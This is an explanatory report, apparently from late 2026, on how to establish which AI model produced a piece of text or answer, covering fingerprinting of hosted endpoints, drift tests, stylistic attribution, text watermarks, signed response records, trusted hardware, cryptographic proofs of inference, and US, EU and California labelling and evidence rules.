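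Of 34 pairs of hosts that offered the same model, ten differed by more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. That threshold is fairly low, since some different models are closely related, but a few of the gaps were large. Llama 3.2 3B at Cloudflare and at Parasail differed by 0.72, well above the typical distance between unrelated models. GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure and from OpenAI differed by 0.39, although both are official sources. Bruckner lists updated weights, permitted quantization and caching among the innocent explanations and doesn't accuse any host of fraud.

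The fingerprint of Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, unexpectedly matched that of the open-weight Qwen3-235B as closely as two halves of one model's answers usually match each other. Palmyra could be a lightly retrained copy of Qwen, but a fingerprint shows only that two models behave alike on these questions. Fingerprints can also miss a known relationship. A model that Nvidia built from Llama 3.3 looked more like Qwen's models than like any Llama, probably because Nvidia had retrained it heavily.

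Bruckner had to exclude models that always reason before they answer, because the method depends on the first word a model outputs. These models are a growing share of those people pay for. The study also tested the fingerprints' stability only over a short time, and an update to a model can make its old fingerprint useless.

### Testing for change over time

An auditor can also compare an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. Such drift tests don't need the weights, so they work for closed models too. Gao and colleagues described using Model Equality Testing this way. The auditor saves answers to a fixed set of prompts, sends the prompts again later with the same settings, and runs the permutation test on the two sets of answers. Mei and colleagues cite several newer drift tests, including one by Chauvin and colleagues (2026) that aims to use as few tokens as possible.

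A drift test can't show that the first set of answers came from the named model. A host that substituted a cheaper model from the first day, and never changed it, would pass every time. Legitimate changes also trigger the test. When DeepSeek moved the name deepseek-flash to a newer version in October, a working drift test should have flagged the endpoint, and the customer would have found the explanation in DeepSeek's change log.

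Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate that runs once a day has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days if nothing changes. To keep the monthly chance at 5%, the auditor has to lower the daily rate to about 0.17%, and then needs more answers to detect the same change. Repeating a failed test the next day with fresh answers takes fewer extra answers and rules out most false alarms, but it can miss a fault as brief as the worst hour of Anthropic's misrouting.

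Once a change is confirmed, an auditor of an open-weight model can look for the cause by comparing the new answers with those from the published weights, older releases, or quantized copies. For a closed model, an outsider can usually establish only that the answers changed and when. Anthropic's engineers needed access to the servers to trace the complaints of August 2025 to misrouted requests and two other bugs.

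## Identifying the model from a piece of text alone

An editor who suspects that a model wrote an op-ed has no log, no access to the service to send it more questions, and perhaps only a paragraph of text. The editor may want to identify the developer, the model family (Claude Opus, for example) or the exact snapshot. In late 2026, the style of a text often reveals the developer if it is Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. It reveals the family less often and almost never reveals a recent snapshot.

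### How a classifier learns each model's habits

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, sent the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on another 1,000 from each. The classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

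A simpler classifier in the same study counts words and two-word phrases, gives each one a weight for each model, and adds up the weights. Training adjusts the weights until the true model usually gets the highest total. "Certainly" and "such as" came to count towards ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" towards Claude. No single phrase is decisive, but several together can be strong evidence. Suppose "certainly" appears in 20% of model A's answers and 5% of model B's. Finding it multiplies the odds of A over B by four. A second, unrelated clue that favours A three to one multiplies the odds by three again, for a combined factor of twelve. With word counts alone, this classifier was right 85.5% of the time.

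The researchers then removed clues to see which mattered. Shuffling the words of each answer left accuracy at 88.9%, so word order contributed little. Shuffling the letters reduced it to 39.1%. A classifier that had only the headings, lists and bold type, with a placeholder instead of the text, still reached 73.1%.

Rewriting reduced accuracy less than one might expect. Accuracy was 91.4% after GPT-4o mini paraphrased every answer and 91.8% after it translated them into Chinese, though it fell to 58.1% with one-paragraph summaries. But Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier for each kind of rewriting, using thousands of examples by the same rewriter. An editor can't do this for an op-ed because they don't know who reworked it or how.

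### Developer, family and exact version

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) provides the best current evidence on single texts. In the study, 34 models from 11 developers wrote short stories, news articles and op-eds. Five recent models then read one text at a time and named the model that wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates. The table shows how often they were right.

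| Detector | Developer, for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts | Developer, for the other eight | Developer, for all texts | Family | Exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
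| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5.2 was better at identifying the exact model when that model was older. It named the right one for 64% of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It usually attributed the 2026 texts to an older model from the same developer. This pattern would be expected if Fable 5.2 learned each model's style from its own training data, which contains little or no text by the newest models.

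The detectors also had to give reasons, and the three best detectors largely agreed. They associated Claude with dry wit and spaces around dashes. They associated GPT models with leaving out the comma before the last item in a list and pointing out gaps in the evidence, and Gemini with mixing curly and straight quotation marks and inventing named sources for its news articles. A copy editor applying a house style would remove several of these clues.

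Models from the same family are hard to tell apart, even for a classifier trained on examples of each. Sun and colleagues' classifier identified which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 wrote a text 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama models in pairs and reported accuracies between 61% and 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. A claim that Opus 5.5 rather than Opus 5 wrote a particular paragraph therefore needs evidence other than style.

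### Later versions, edited text and short passages

Developers release new versions faster than anyone can retrain a classifier. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Who's Behind the Text?*, using four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. They trained several methods to identify the model family using only text from the oldest version of each, then tested them on the other three. They also tested the methods on new kinds of writing: patents and answers from a technical forum.

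Like API-TAIL, their own method, ATLAS, uses surprisal. For each family, the researchers adapt a copy of an open-weight model until it predicts that family's text well. ATLAS then compares the probabilities that the copies assign to each token of a new text. It limits how much any one token can count and picks the family with the best average. With five families, random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

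| Texts in the test | Sun and colleagues' method | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Same versions and kinds of writing as in training | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| New kinds of writing | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Later versions | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| Both | 65.3% | 74.3% |

A seller of detection software would probably quote the figure in the first row. The last row is closer to an editor's situation, but its figure is still for unedited text of roughly 90 to 220 words.

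Modarres and colleagues tested their classifier on original and edited answers from eight models, each from a different family. It identified the model correctly for 81% of the original answers. Accuracy fell to 56% after another model paraphrased each answer in full and the researchers trimmed both ends and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation. With only 50 words of this altered text, accuracy was 22 to 27%, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and was higher for the last 50 words than for the first 50.

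The task also affects how easily a model can be identified. A classifier trained on other sets of prompts recognised 95% of answers that argued a point or gave advice, but only 36% of those that rewrote a text supplied by the user. Rewriting leaves the model fewer choices in which its habits can show.

### Pooling evidence from several answers

A reader with many texts from the same source can do much better. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *READER*, collected answers from 100 models to 500 requests, mostly about software work. Their method, also called READER, can use whatever answers are available, without the special questions that LLMmap needs.

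An open-weight model first reads each request and answer. Its internal calculations produce a long list of numbers for every token of the answer. READER averages these lists and also measures how they drift between the beginning and the end. A simple classifier turns the result into a probability for each of the 100 models. To combine K answers, READER gives each candidate model c the score

S(c) = (1/K) × [log q₁(c) + log q₂(c) + … + log q_K(c)]

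where q₁(c) is the probability that the first answer came from c, and so on. The candidate with the highest score wins. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so weak clues grow quickly if they are independent. If each answer favours A over B by a factor of 1.2 on average, 20 answers favour it by a factor of about 38, and 100 answers by more than 80 million.

READER identified the correct model 50.4% of the time from one answer and 96.2% of the time from 100 answers. With 100 answers, it made 19 errors in 500 decisions, each time confusing two models of the same family. Pooling answers therefore identifies the family first, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about the version.

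The gain disappears when the new answers differ too much from the ones used in training. When Liu and colleagues cut each answer to its first 32 tokens, accuracy with 100 answers dropped to 15.9%. On mathematics problems it was 33.0%. Pooling also assumes that a single model wrote all the answers. If someone had collected 100 replies from ChatGPT while its router was active, the replies would have come from two or more models, but READER would have returned one name for all of them.

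### When the true model is missing from the list

Most of these tests use a closed list, which means that the true source is always among the candidates. In practice it may be a model that the classifier has never encountered, and an ordinary classifier can't report that. It gives each candidate k a score s(k) and converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

p(k) = exp(s(k)) / [exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … + exp(s(N))]

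The classifier's probabilities for the N candidates always add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a model outside the list. These probabilities depend only on the differences between the candidates' scores. Suppose a text scores 2, 0 and −1 for models A, B and C, which gives A a probability of 84%. A text that resembles none of them might score −6, −8 and −9, but the differences are the same, so the classifier again reports 84% for A.

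Sun and colleagues trained their classifier with one model left out at a time. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. A classifier that is 97.1% accurate on the models it was trained on can therefore be wrong about every text from a model it wasn't trained on.

Results for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, show how much the list of candidate models matters. Ko and colleagues trained a version of ATLAS that could only answer GPT, Claude or Gemini, so it could not identify K2.6's texts correctly. It found Claude the closest match for 85.2% of them. In Desai and colleagues' study, which used different texts, Fable 5.2 worked without a list and attributed 77% of the K2.6 texts to Moonshot.

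An obvious remedy is to let the classifier answer "none of these". Ko and colleagues tested this by rejecting a text when none of the three adapted copies predicted it better than the original open-weight model did. This rule rejected 68% of the texts from Falcon3 and 75% of those from Granite 3.0, two older models with no reported training on the outputs of GPT, Claude or Gemini. For seven recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese developers, it rejected at most 0.4%. The option therefore failed on the models an editor is more likely to encounter today.

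Removing the list doesn't solve the problem either. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts written by Kimi K3, the successor to K2.6. If a magazine received equal numbers of stories from Claude and Kimi K3, nearly half of Fable 5.2's "Claude" verdicts would be wrong, even though it was right about 99.8% of the texts from the three largest developers.

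Distillation may explain Kimi K3's stylistic resemblance to Claude, because a model trained on another's outputs picks up its style. Sun and colleagues trained a Llama and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT conversations, and a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude. The resemblance is consistent with that accusation but doesn't prove it, since similar training data could also produce similar styles.

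### Asking a model for its name

If the text comes from a chatbot that is still available, you can ask it which model it is, but the answer is unreliable. A model can't inspect its own weights or the label on its endpoint, so it gets the name from its training data or from instructions in the conversation. Much of the training data dates from before the model had a name, and text from the web contains many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT. Developers can correct this with further training or by putting the name in the system prompt, but an app's maker can just as easily put a different name there. In Cai and colleagues' audit of hosts, a false name often changed the answer.

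*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) distinguishes several forms of identity confusion in language models. A model may claim to be another model when asked directly, name the wrong company as its creator, refer users to another product's documentation, or claim abilities that only another model has. A mention of OpenAI's help pages is therefore weak evidence that an OpenAI model wrote the text.

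A chatbot normally has no record of other people's conversations, so when asked whether it wrote a text, it can only judge the style. The literary magazine Granta was mocked in May 2026 for asking Claude whether AI had written a story that later won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The writer was cleared of misconduct.

Desai and colleagues found that the newest models are good at judging whether a human or an AI wrote a text. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written ones. That skill doesn't extend to naming the model. A chatbot that answers "yes, I wrote this" may have recognised only that the text reads like AI.

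### How a text watermark works

A developer can make its models' text easier to recognise by adding a watermark as they write. Google DeepMind published a method for this, SynthID-Text, in 2024. Anthropic uses a version of it, which Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, "overcast" and "grey" would both do, and software normally picks one at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the last few words settle the choice. A simplified version has four steps:

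1. The software draws two candidate words from the model's predictions.
2. It combines the key with the preceding words to mark each candidate 0 or 1. The marks look like coin tosses, but anyone with the key can reproduce them.
3. It uses a candidate marked 1 if there is one. If both have the same mark, it picks either.
4. A detector with the key later works out the mark of every word in the text and counts the ones.

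SynthID-Text runs several such rounds for each word. Because the marks change with the preceding words, the method doesn't favour "grey" over "overcast" in general, and readers don't notice the watermark. About half the words in ordinary text have the mark 1, compared with 75% in watermarked text wherever the two candidates differ, because both candidates get a 0 only a quarter of the time.

The detector needs enough word choices to distinguish watermarked text, where 75% of choices score 1, from unwatermarked text, where 50% do. With 100 choices, it can flag any text in which at least 62 score 1. Unwatermarked text reaches that threshold about 1% of the time, while nearly all watermarked text does. With 20 choices, the detector must set the threshold at 16 to keep false alarms below 1%, and it then misses more than half of watermarked texts. Facts and computer code also weaken the watermark,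 because they often allow only one correct next word.

Rewording damages a watermark out of proportion to the number of words changed. Suppose each mark depends on a word and the four before it. If someone changes a quarter of the words at random, all five stay intact 0.75⁵ of the time, or 24%. A text with 100 choices would then have about 56 ones instead of 75, and the detector would catch it about one time in eight.

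The published figures for OpenAI's watermark show a similar drop. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target of 1% false alarms, but only 17% once a quarter of the words have changed. If a teacher checked 200 essays of that length, 20 of them written by ChatGPT and edited that much, the detector would catch three or four of the 20 and wrongly flag about two of the other 180.

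### What a watermark identifies and who uses one

A watermark points to whoever holds the key, usually a developer. Anthropic's detector estimates how likely it is that Claude had a part in a text, but it can't recognise another company's watermark or show that a human wrote the text. By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. It described a detected mark only as a sign that Claude had processed the text, so a positive result would not show whether Fable 5 wrote an answer or handed the request to Opus 4.8.

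The watermark also doesn't always identify the original writer. If Claude translates an article by GPT-6 Astra, the translation carries Claude's watermark because Claude chose every word of it. If Claude only corrects the commas in a student's essay, it may change too little for the watermark to be detected. A missing watermark proves little, because the text may be short, reworded or older than the scheme. The watermark may also fail on six of the older Claude models when a customer changes the temperature or a similar setting.

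Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all watermark at least some text in 2026, partly because of new EU rules. Anthropic does so worldwide, including when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. OpenAI's system, textGrain, covers eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, and API customers anywhere can switch it on (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). Google has built SynthID into Gemini and published the code for text (InfoQ, 2026). The software that picks the words applies the watermark, so anyone who runs an open-weight model can add one with Google's code or just as easily leave it out.

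Most readers can't check a text for these watermarks, so they can judge only by its style. Anthropic offers its detector to regulators, journalists, researchers and some other organisations in a private preview. OpenAI is giving researchers access first, and in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* it describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations".

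## Signed records and hardware proof of which model answered

A provider can attach evidence of which model wrote an answer as the model writes it. A reader who has only the text has to infer the model from its style or a watermark. Anthropic's response record names the model but is unsigned, so anyone who passes it on can edit it. According to Sun Media, people in industry and law want every response to come with a hardware-signed statement of the model's identifier, its precision, a hash of its weights and a hash of the system prompt.

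A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text or file. Changing a single letter produces a completely different hash, and nobody can realistically construct another text with the same hash. A digital signature shows who vouches for something. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

### AEX and the signed answer

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) combines these tools into an extension for existing APIs, partly in response to the reseller audit by Zhang and colleagues. The customer adds one field to the request, and the API returns the answer in its usual form with a signed statement attached.

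In the following example, the text and the four-character codes are invented (real hashes have 64 characters):

1. A tenant's app sends the question "Can my landlord keep the deposit?", which has the hash 7c1e.
2. The model answers, "Only for unpaid rent or damage. Call Ms Lee on 555-0142." The hash of this answer is a94f.
3. The provider signs the pair 7c1e and a94f.
4. A company that relays answers to the app removes phone numbers. It deletes the second sentence, which changes the hash to 3d20.
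5. The company signs a receipt for the change from a94f to 3d20. It also signs a final statement that links 7c1e to 3d20 and contains the provider's signature and the receipt.

The app hashes its own copy of the question and the answer it received. If it gets 7c1e and 3d20, and the signatures connect these hashes through a94f, the record is intact. If someone later changes "Only" to "Always", the answer's hash is no longer 3d20 and the check fails.

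However, the app never receives the deleted sentence. The relay company could have changed "Only" to "Always" itself and signed a receipt for the change, and every signature would still be valid. The receipt shows who takes responsibility for a change, but not whether the change was reasonable.

Intermediaries can sign receipts for changes to the request in the same way. Some intermediaries add harmless details such as tracking numbers, so the customer can choose which fields the request hash covers. The hash can also record that a field was absent, so if the customer didn't set a temperature and an intermediary added one without a receipt, the hashes would not match.

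Long answers usually arrive in pieces, which someone could drop or reorder. AEX links the pieces in a chain. In simplified form, with H as the hash function:

c₀ = H(request)

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, H(i, pieceᵢ))

Each code depends on the one before it, so the last code depends on the request and on every piece in order. The provider signs that last code and can also sign checkpoints along the way. If the connection breaks after piece 40 and the last checkpoint came at piece 30, the customer can still verify the first 30. When a relay rewrites the stream, the rewritten pieces no longer match the provider's chain. AEX then forbids checkpoints, so the customer can't verify any of the answer until it ends.

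Guan timed the checks in five situations on a single computer with a simulated model. The median time to verify an answer was between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds in each situation, and all 100 timed runs passed. The signatures would therefore hardly delay an answer, but Guan has not yet tested the scheme between real companies.

### What a signature can't show

Guan notes that a valid AEX signature doesn't prove which weights ran or that the provider added no hidden instructions, and that a dishonest signer can sign a false statement. The signature also covers the model name if the response has a field for it, so a provider that served GPT-6 Luna as GPT-6 Astra would be signing a false label. The customer could keep the signed label as evidence but couldn't tell that it was false. A signature also wouldn't have exposed the hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5, because the named model did answer.

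AEX would be more useful against unofficial resellers. A reseller can't forge OpenAI's signature, and relabelling an answer from Luna as Astra's would change the hash. The reseller could still sign the answer with its own key, so customers have to decide in advance whose signatures they accept. None of this works unless the developers sign their answers.

### Measuring the software and weights in isolated hardware

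A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer whose contents the computer's owner can't read or alter. After their software tests had failed to detect subtle substitutions, Cai and colleagues built an endpoint using one. They ran the main program in a protected virtual machine on the processor and extended the protection to an Nvidia graphics chip.

When the machine starts, the hardware measures the core of the operating system and a start-up program by hashing them. The start-up program checks the disk, and the program that runs the model then checks the hash of the weights. The processor signs a report of the measurements, and the customer compares them with the values that the published software should produce. The program that runs the model also creates its own key, which lets the customer confirm that the connection ends inside the isolated machine.

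Cai and colleagues measured the cost with Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip:

| | Without isolation | With isolation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, 1 request | 117 | 99 | 15.4% |
| Tokens per second, 64 simultaneous requests | 971 | 943 | 2.9% |
| Delay before the first token, 1 request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% |
| Delay before the first token, 64 simultaneous requests | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% |

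They consider the 2.9% loss the most relevant figure for a host, which typically serves many customers at once and charges by the token. Current top models are far larger and run on many chips, so their loss could differ.

The customer still has to trust the chip maker, because a design flaw or a leaked key could let a host produce a false report. The customer also needs a trustworthy hash to compare with. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and calculate the hash. For a closed model, an unchanged hash shows only that the name still refers to the same weights, so a provider that served a cheaper model from the first day would pass, as it would in a drift test.

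Hardware proof doesn't cover anything outside the isolated machine. An app can add instructions before a request arrives, and a router can send the request to another machine. A report about the machine also doesn't by itself identify which answers came from it. Guan therefore suggests combining both methods by having the program inside the isolated machine sign each request and answer.

The host Chutes already sells access to a version of Gemma 4 31B that runs in a trusted execution environment, and charges by the token. It discloses that it uses Nvidia's 4-bit copy of the weights, which gives slightly different results from Google's 16-bit original. A customer checking the service has to use the hash of Nvidia's copy, because the hash of Google's weights would not match.

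### Mathematical proofs of the whole calculation

With a zero-knowledge proof, the customer doesn't have to trust a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to a specific set of weights without revealing them. It then sends each answer with a proof that the committed weights produce that output for that request. Anyone can check the proof in seconds or less.

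Such a short proof can cover a huge calculation because a model's work is mostly long sums. In a method called sumcheck, the provider states the total of, say, a million numbers. In each round, the checker sends a random number, the provider replies with a small formula, and the number of terms left to check halves. After 20 rounds, only one value is left to check. A provider that began with a false total would have to keep its replies consistent with random numbers it couldn't predict, and would almost certainly fail.

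Producing the proof is expensive. The provider has to repeat the calculation in a kind of exact arithmetic that AI chips aren't built for, and account for every intermediate result. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected the costs that the developers of these systems report. The hardware, precision and input lengths differ, so the table is not a ranking:

| Proof system | Model | Reported cost | Hardware |
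|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens | One A100 graphics chip |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds for one pass | Ordinary server |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 174 tokens per minute | Ordinary server |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 86 tokens per minute | Ordinary server |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | About 0.3 seconds per generated token | Ordinary server |
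| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 tokens per second | One H100 graphics chip |

The zkLLM figure is for a single pass, and a model needs another pass for each new token. DeepProve covers a whole generated answer, but at its speed, proving a 300-token answer from the tiny GPT-2 would take almost two minutes. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer in two parts. Each part's proof is less than 4 kilobytes, but proving one of the parts took about 6.3 seconds, even in networks no wider than the smallest GPT-2.

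Attestable reported a much higher speed, 53 tokens per second, which would make proofs practical for a chat app. The company called these alpha results, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that, as of 12 August 2026, Attestable had not said which proof system it used or released anything that would let others repeat the benchmark. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether the product serves its purpose of preventing a cheating provider from producing a false proof.

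Even a sound proof covers only the calculation that the provider committed to. Many of these systems first convert the model to whole numbers, so the proof may apply to a slightly different version from the one that normally runs. Xia and colleagues also warn that a provider can keep a model's advertised size but choose weights that make it behave like a much smaller one. The proof would still be valid because those weights did run. Customers can guard against this by comparing the commitment with published weights, but a closed model's weights aren't published.

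### Checking only part of the work

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by checking a small random sample of the calculation. A neural network calculates its output in layers, each from the numbers in the layer before. The host commits to all of these numbers before it knows which ones the checker will ask for. The checker picks a number in the output, obtains the numbers that fed into it and recalculates it with the genuine weights. It then picks one of those inputs and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the request.

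Suppose two inputs, 2 and 3, have genuine weights of 0.5 and 1. The next number should be 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 4. A host that ran a different model, with a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5, would have committed to 3.8, and the check would fail.

Checking isolated numbers at random works less well than checking a complete path, because models differed mostly in the later layers. A complete path includes those layers and connects the output to the customer's request.

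In experiments with Llama 2 7B and an image classifier, this method cut the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. It caught every substitute that behaved very differently from the genuine model, and several attempts to forge the intermediate numbers failed. The guarantee is weaker than that of a full proof because it covers only substitutes that behave very differently, so a quantized copy might pass.

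Repeated checks can make up for a low detection rate. If a host substituted a fifth of its answers and each check caught a substituted answer 10% of the time, 2% of all checks would catch a substitution. After 200 checks, the chance of catching at least one would be about 98%.

Two hosts can also run the same request. If their results differ, a referee compares their intermediate results at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. Thirty rounds are enough to find one disputed step among a billion, and the referee recalculates only that step. This works only if at least one host is honest and both get identical results when they run the same model. Cai and colleagues found that their own copies of Llama and Gemma didn't give identical results by default, so the hosts would first need to remove the small differences that hardware and software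 introduce.

Xia and colleagues also suggest that providers could commit to every calculation but prove only random samples or disputed answers. This would reduce the computation needed for proofs, and providers still wouldn't know in advance which answers they would have to prove.

### Keeping weights and requests private

Developers have reason to keep their weights secret, and most of these methods allow that. Neither a hash nor a zero-knowledge proof reveals the weights. The method of Anchuri and colleagues reveals some of the model's internal numbers at every check. They describe adding zero-knowledge techniques as possible future work. This would slow the checks, but they expect them to remain much faster than full proofs.

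Isolated hardware can keep the weights private, but Cai and colleagues' design requires the provider to publish the software that runs them. Otherwise a customer has a valid measurement of an unknown program. A company that considers its serving software a trade secret might refuse. Publication would also let outsiders inspect the code for a restriction like Fable 5's, but a developer could still train the restriction into the private weights, where outsiders couldn't see it.

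Signed records can also endanger the customer's privacy. Someone who obtains the hash of a short request can hash likely questions until one matches. Guan proposes that the customer add a long random number, called a nonce, to the request before hashing it. An observer would then have to guess both the question and the number. The receipts can still reveal which companies handled a request and that one of them changed the answer, so Guan advises choosing carefully which records to store or publish. Isolated hardware has an advantage here because it can also hide a customer's prompts from the host.

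### What a court would need

US federal courts treat the authenticity of a record separately from its reliability. To authenticate a record, the party offering it needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. One way to meet that standard is Rule 901(b)(9), under which the party describes a process and shows that it gives accurate results. The rule is optional, though Sun Media presented it as a duty to identify the system behind electronic evidence.

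Courts seldom discuss the rule. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review's online edition, found 19 federal opinions on it between January 2020 and April 2026. The party offering the evidence had used the rule in only two of these cases. Thirteen of the opinions mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge as a way to authenticate the evidence.

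Suppose the tenant sues over bad advice from the app. The tenant's testimony and a screenshot might be enough to show what the app displayed. A signed record would help if the company claimed that the tenant had edited the answer. If the dispute were about whether the company had used the model it advertised, the tenant would also need evidence about the weights, such as a hardware report.

The requirements are stricter when a party offers an AI system's output as evidence of a fact, such as a program's finding that two works of art are similar. Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, presents a revised draft of a new Rule 707. The rule would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to such output when no expert presents it, and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced it. According to the draft's notes, courts should consider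 what records the system keeps and whether others can reproduce or audit the output. A snapshot name, the settings and a hash of the weights would help with both, but they would not show that the output is correct, and under the notes proof of authenticity alone is not enough.

The draft may never become law. The committee decided in May 2026 to consult technical experts before asking for public comments on the new version. In the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, Williams (2026) reports that the committee above it also declined to act in June, and that the Justice Department thought the existing rule on experts already covered AI evidence. According to the Texas essay, the draft could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing"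 the project.

Furman's committee has also drafted a rule for claims that someone used AI to fabricate evidence. The challenger would first have to present evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. If the company accused the tenant of fabricating the whole conversation, a signature made at the time of the answer would help the tenant meet that standard.

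The committee has held this draft back because few such disputes have reached the courts. In a survey of the federal judiciary, only 15 judges reported dealing with deepfake issues. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Meta had warned that deepfakes could cause difficulties in US courts.

### What auditors and ordinary users would need

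An auditor can't rely on inspecting one machine, because a host could direct auditors to a genuine model and send its customers to a cheaper one. The auditor needs signed records from ordinary customers' requests, each linked to a hardware report or a proof. For an open-weight model, the auditor can compare the weights hash with the hash of the published file at the promised precision. A hash of the system prompt would also show when the host changed its instructions, even if the host kept the wording secret.

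Ordinary users won't compare hashes, so their software has to do it. Guan proposes separate results for complete, cut-off, altered, and unsigned answers. A customer can also require a signature, in which case a service that can't provide one should return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

In the tenant's case, that customer is the app's maker. The signature covers the app's whole request, including the system prompt, but the tenant knows only the question. Unless the app reveals the rest, the tenant can't repeat the check and has to trust the app's report of the result.

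## Legal duties to label AI output with the system and version

California, the European Union and China now require AI providers to label at least some of what their systems produce. Of the three, only California requires the label to include the system's version, and its law doesn't apply to text.

### What California's hidden label must contain

California passed the AI Transparency Act (SB 942) in 2024. A second bill, AB 853, postponed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, according to the text posted by Sidley, and added duties for online platforms, websites that offer models for download, and makers of cameras and phones. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000, which rewrote much of the act and took effect immediately.

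Summaries from summer 2026 are therefore out of date. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a law firm's guide from 3 August, described an act that covered only systems with more than a million monthly users and required providers to offer a visible label. SB 1000 removed both rules. Its text, reproduced by CalMatters, covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that the public can use in California. The exceptions are video games without user-generated content and, until 2029, systems that mainly serve as assistive technology for people with disabilities.

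These providers must put a hidden label in every image, video or audio recording that their system creates or alters. The label has to give:

- the provider's name
- the name and "version information" of the system
- the time and date
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it.

The label can contain these details or link to a permanent web page that does. It must be extremely difficult to remove and be compatible with widely recognised industry standards. The whole duty applies only as far as it is technically feasible. Cropping a picture or changing its colours doesn't trigger it.

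The act's definition of generative AI includes systems that write text, but the labelling duty does not cover text. If a chatbot draws a floor plan and writes a paragraph about it, only the floor plan needs a label.

AGORA's copy of the original act, *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), shows that it required a "version number". SB 1000 changed this to "version information" without defining the term. A provider might argue that a broad release name is enough, even if several snapshots share it. The act also requires the system's version, and the system may not be the same as the model. ChatGPT runs different models depending on a customer's plan and chosen effort level. If ChatGPT as a whole counts as the system, a label could give the app's name and version without identifying the model that generated the image.

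Each provider must also offer a free tool that lets anyone upload a file, or enter its web address, to check whether that provider's system created or altered it. Someone with a picture of unknown origin might have to try many tools, since each one covers only its own provider's system. SB 1000 lets a provider send users to a third party's tool instead, and a shared tool could read many companies' labels if they all followed one standard.

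The state's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue for $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a full year would cost about $1.8 million. Individuals can't sue under the act, so a person misled by an unlabelled picture would have to rely on other laws or persuade one of these officials to sue.

### How a C2PA manifest describes an image

California's act does not name a particular standard. The usual choice is the standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026) mentions C2PA's tools as a way to read the new labels.

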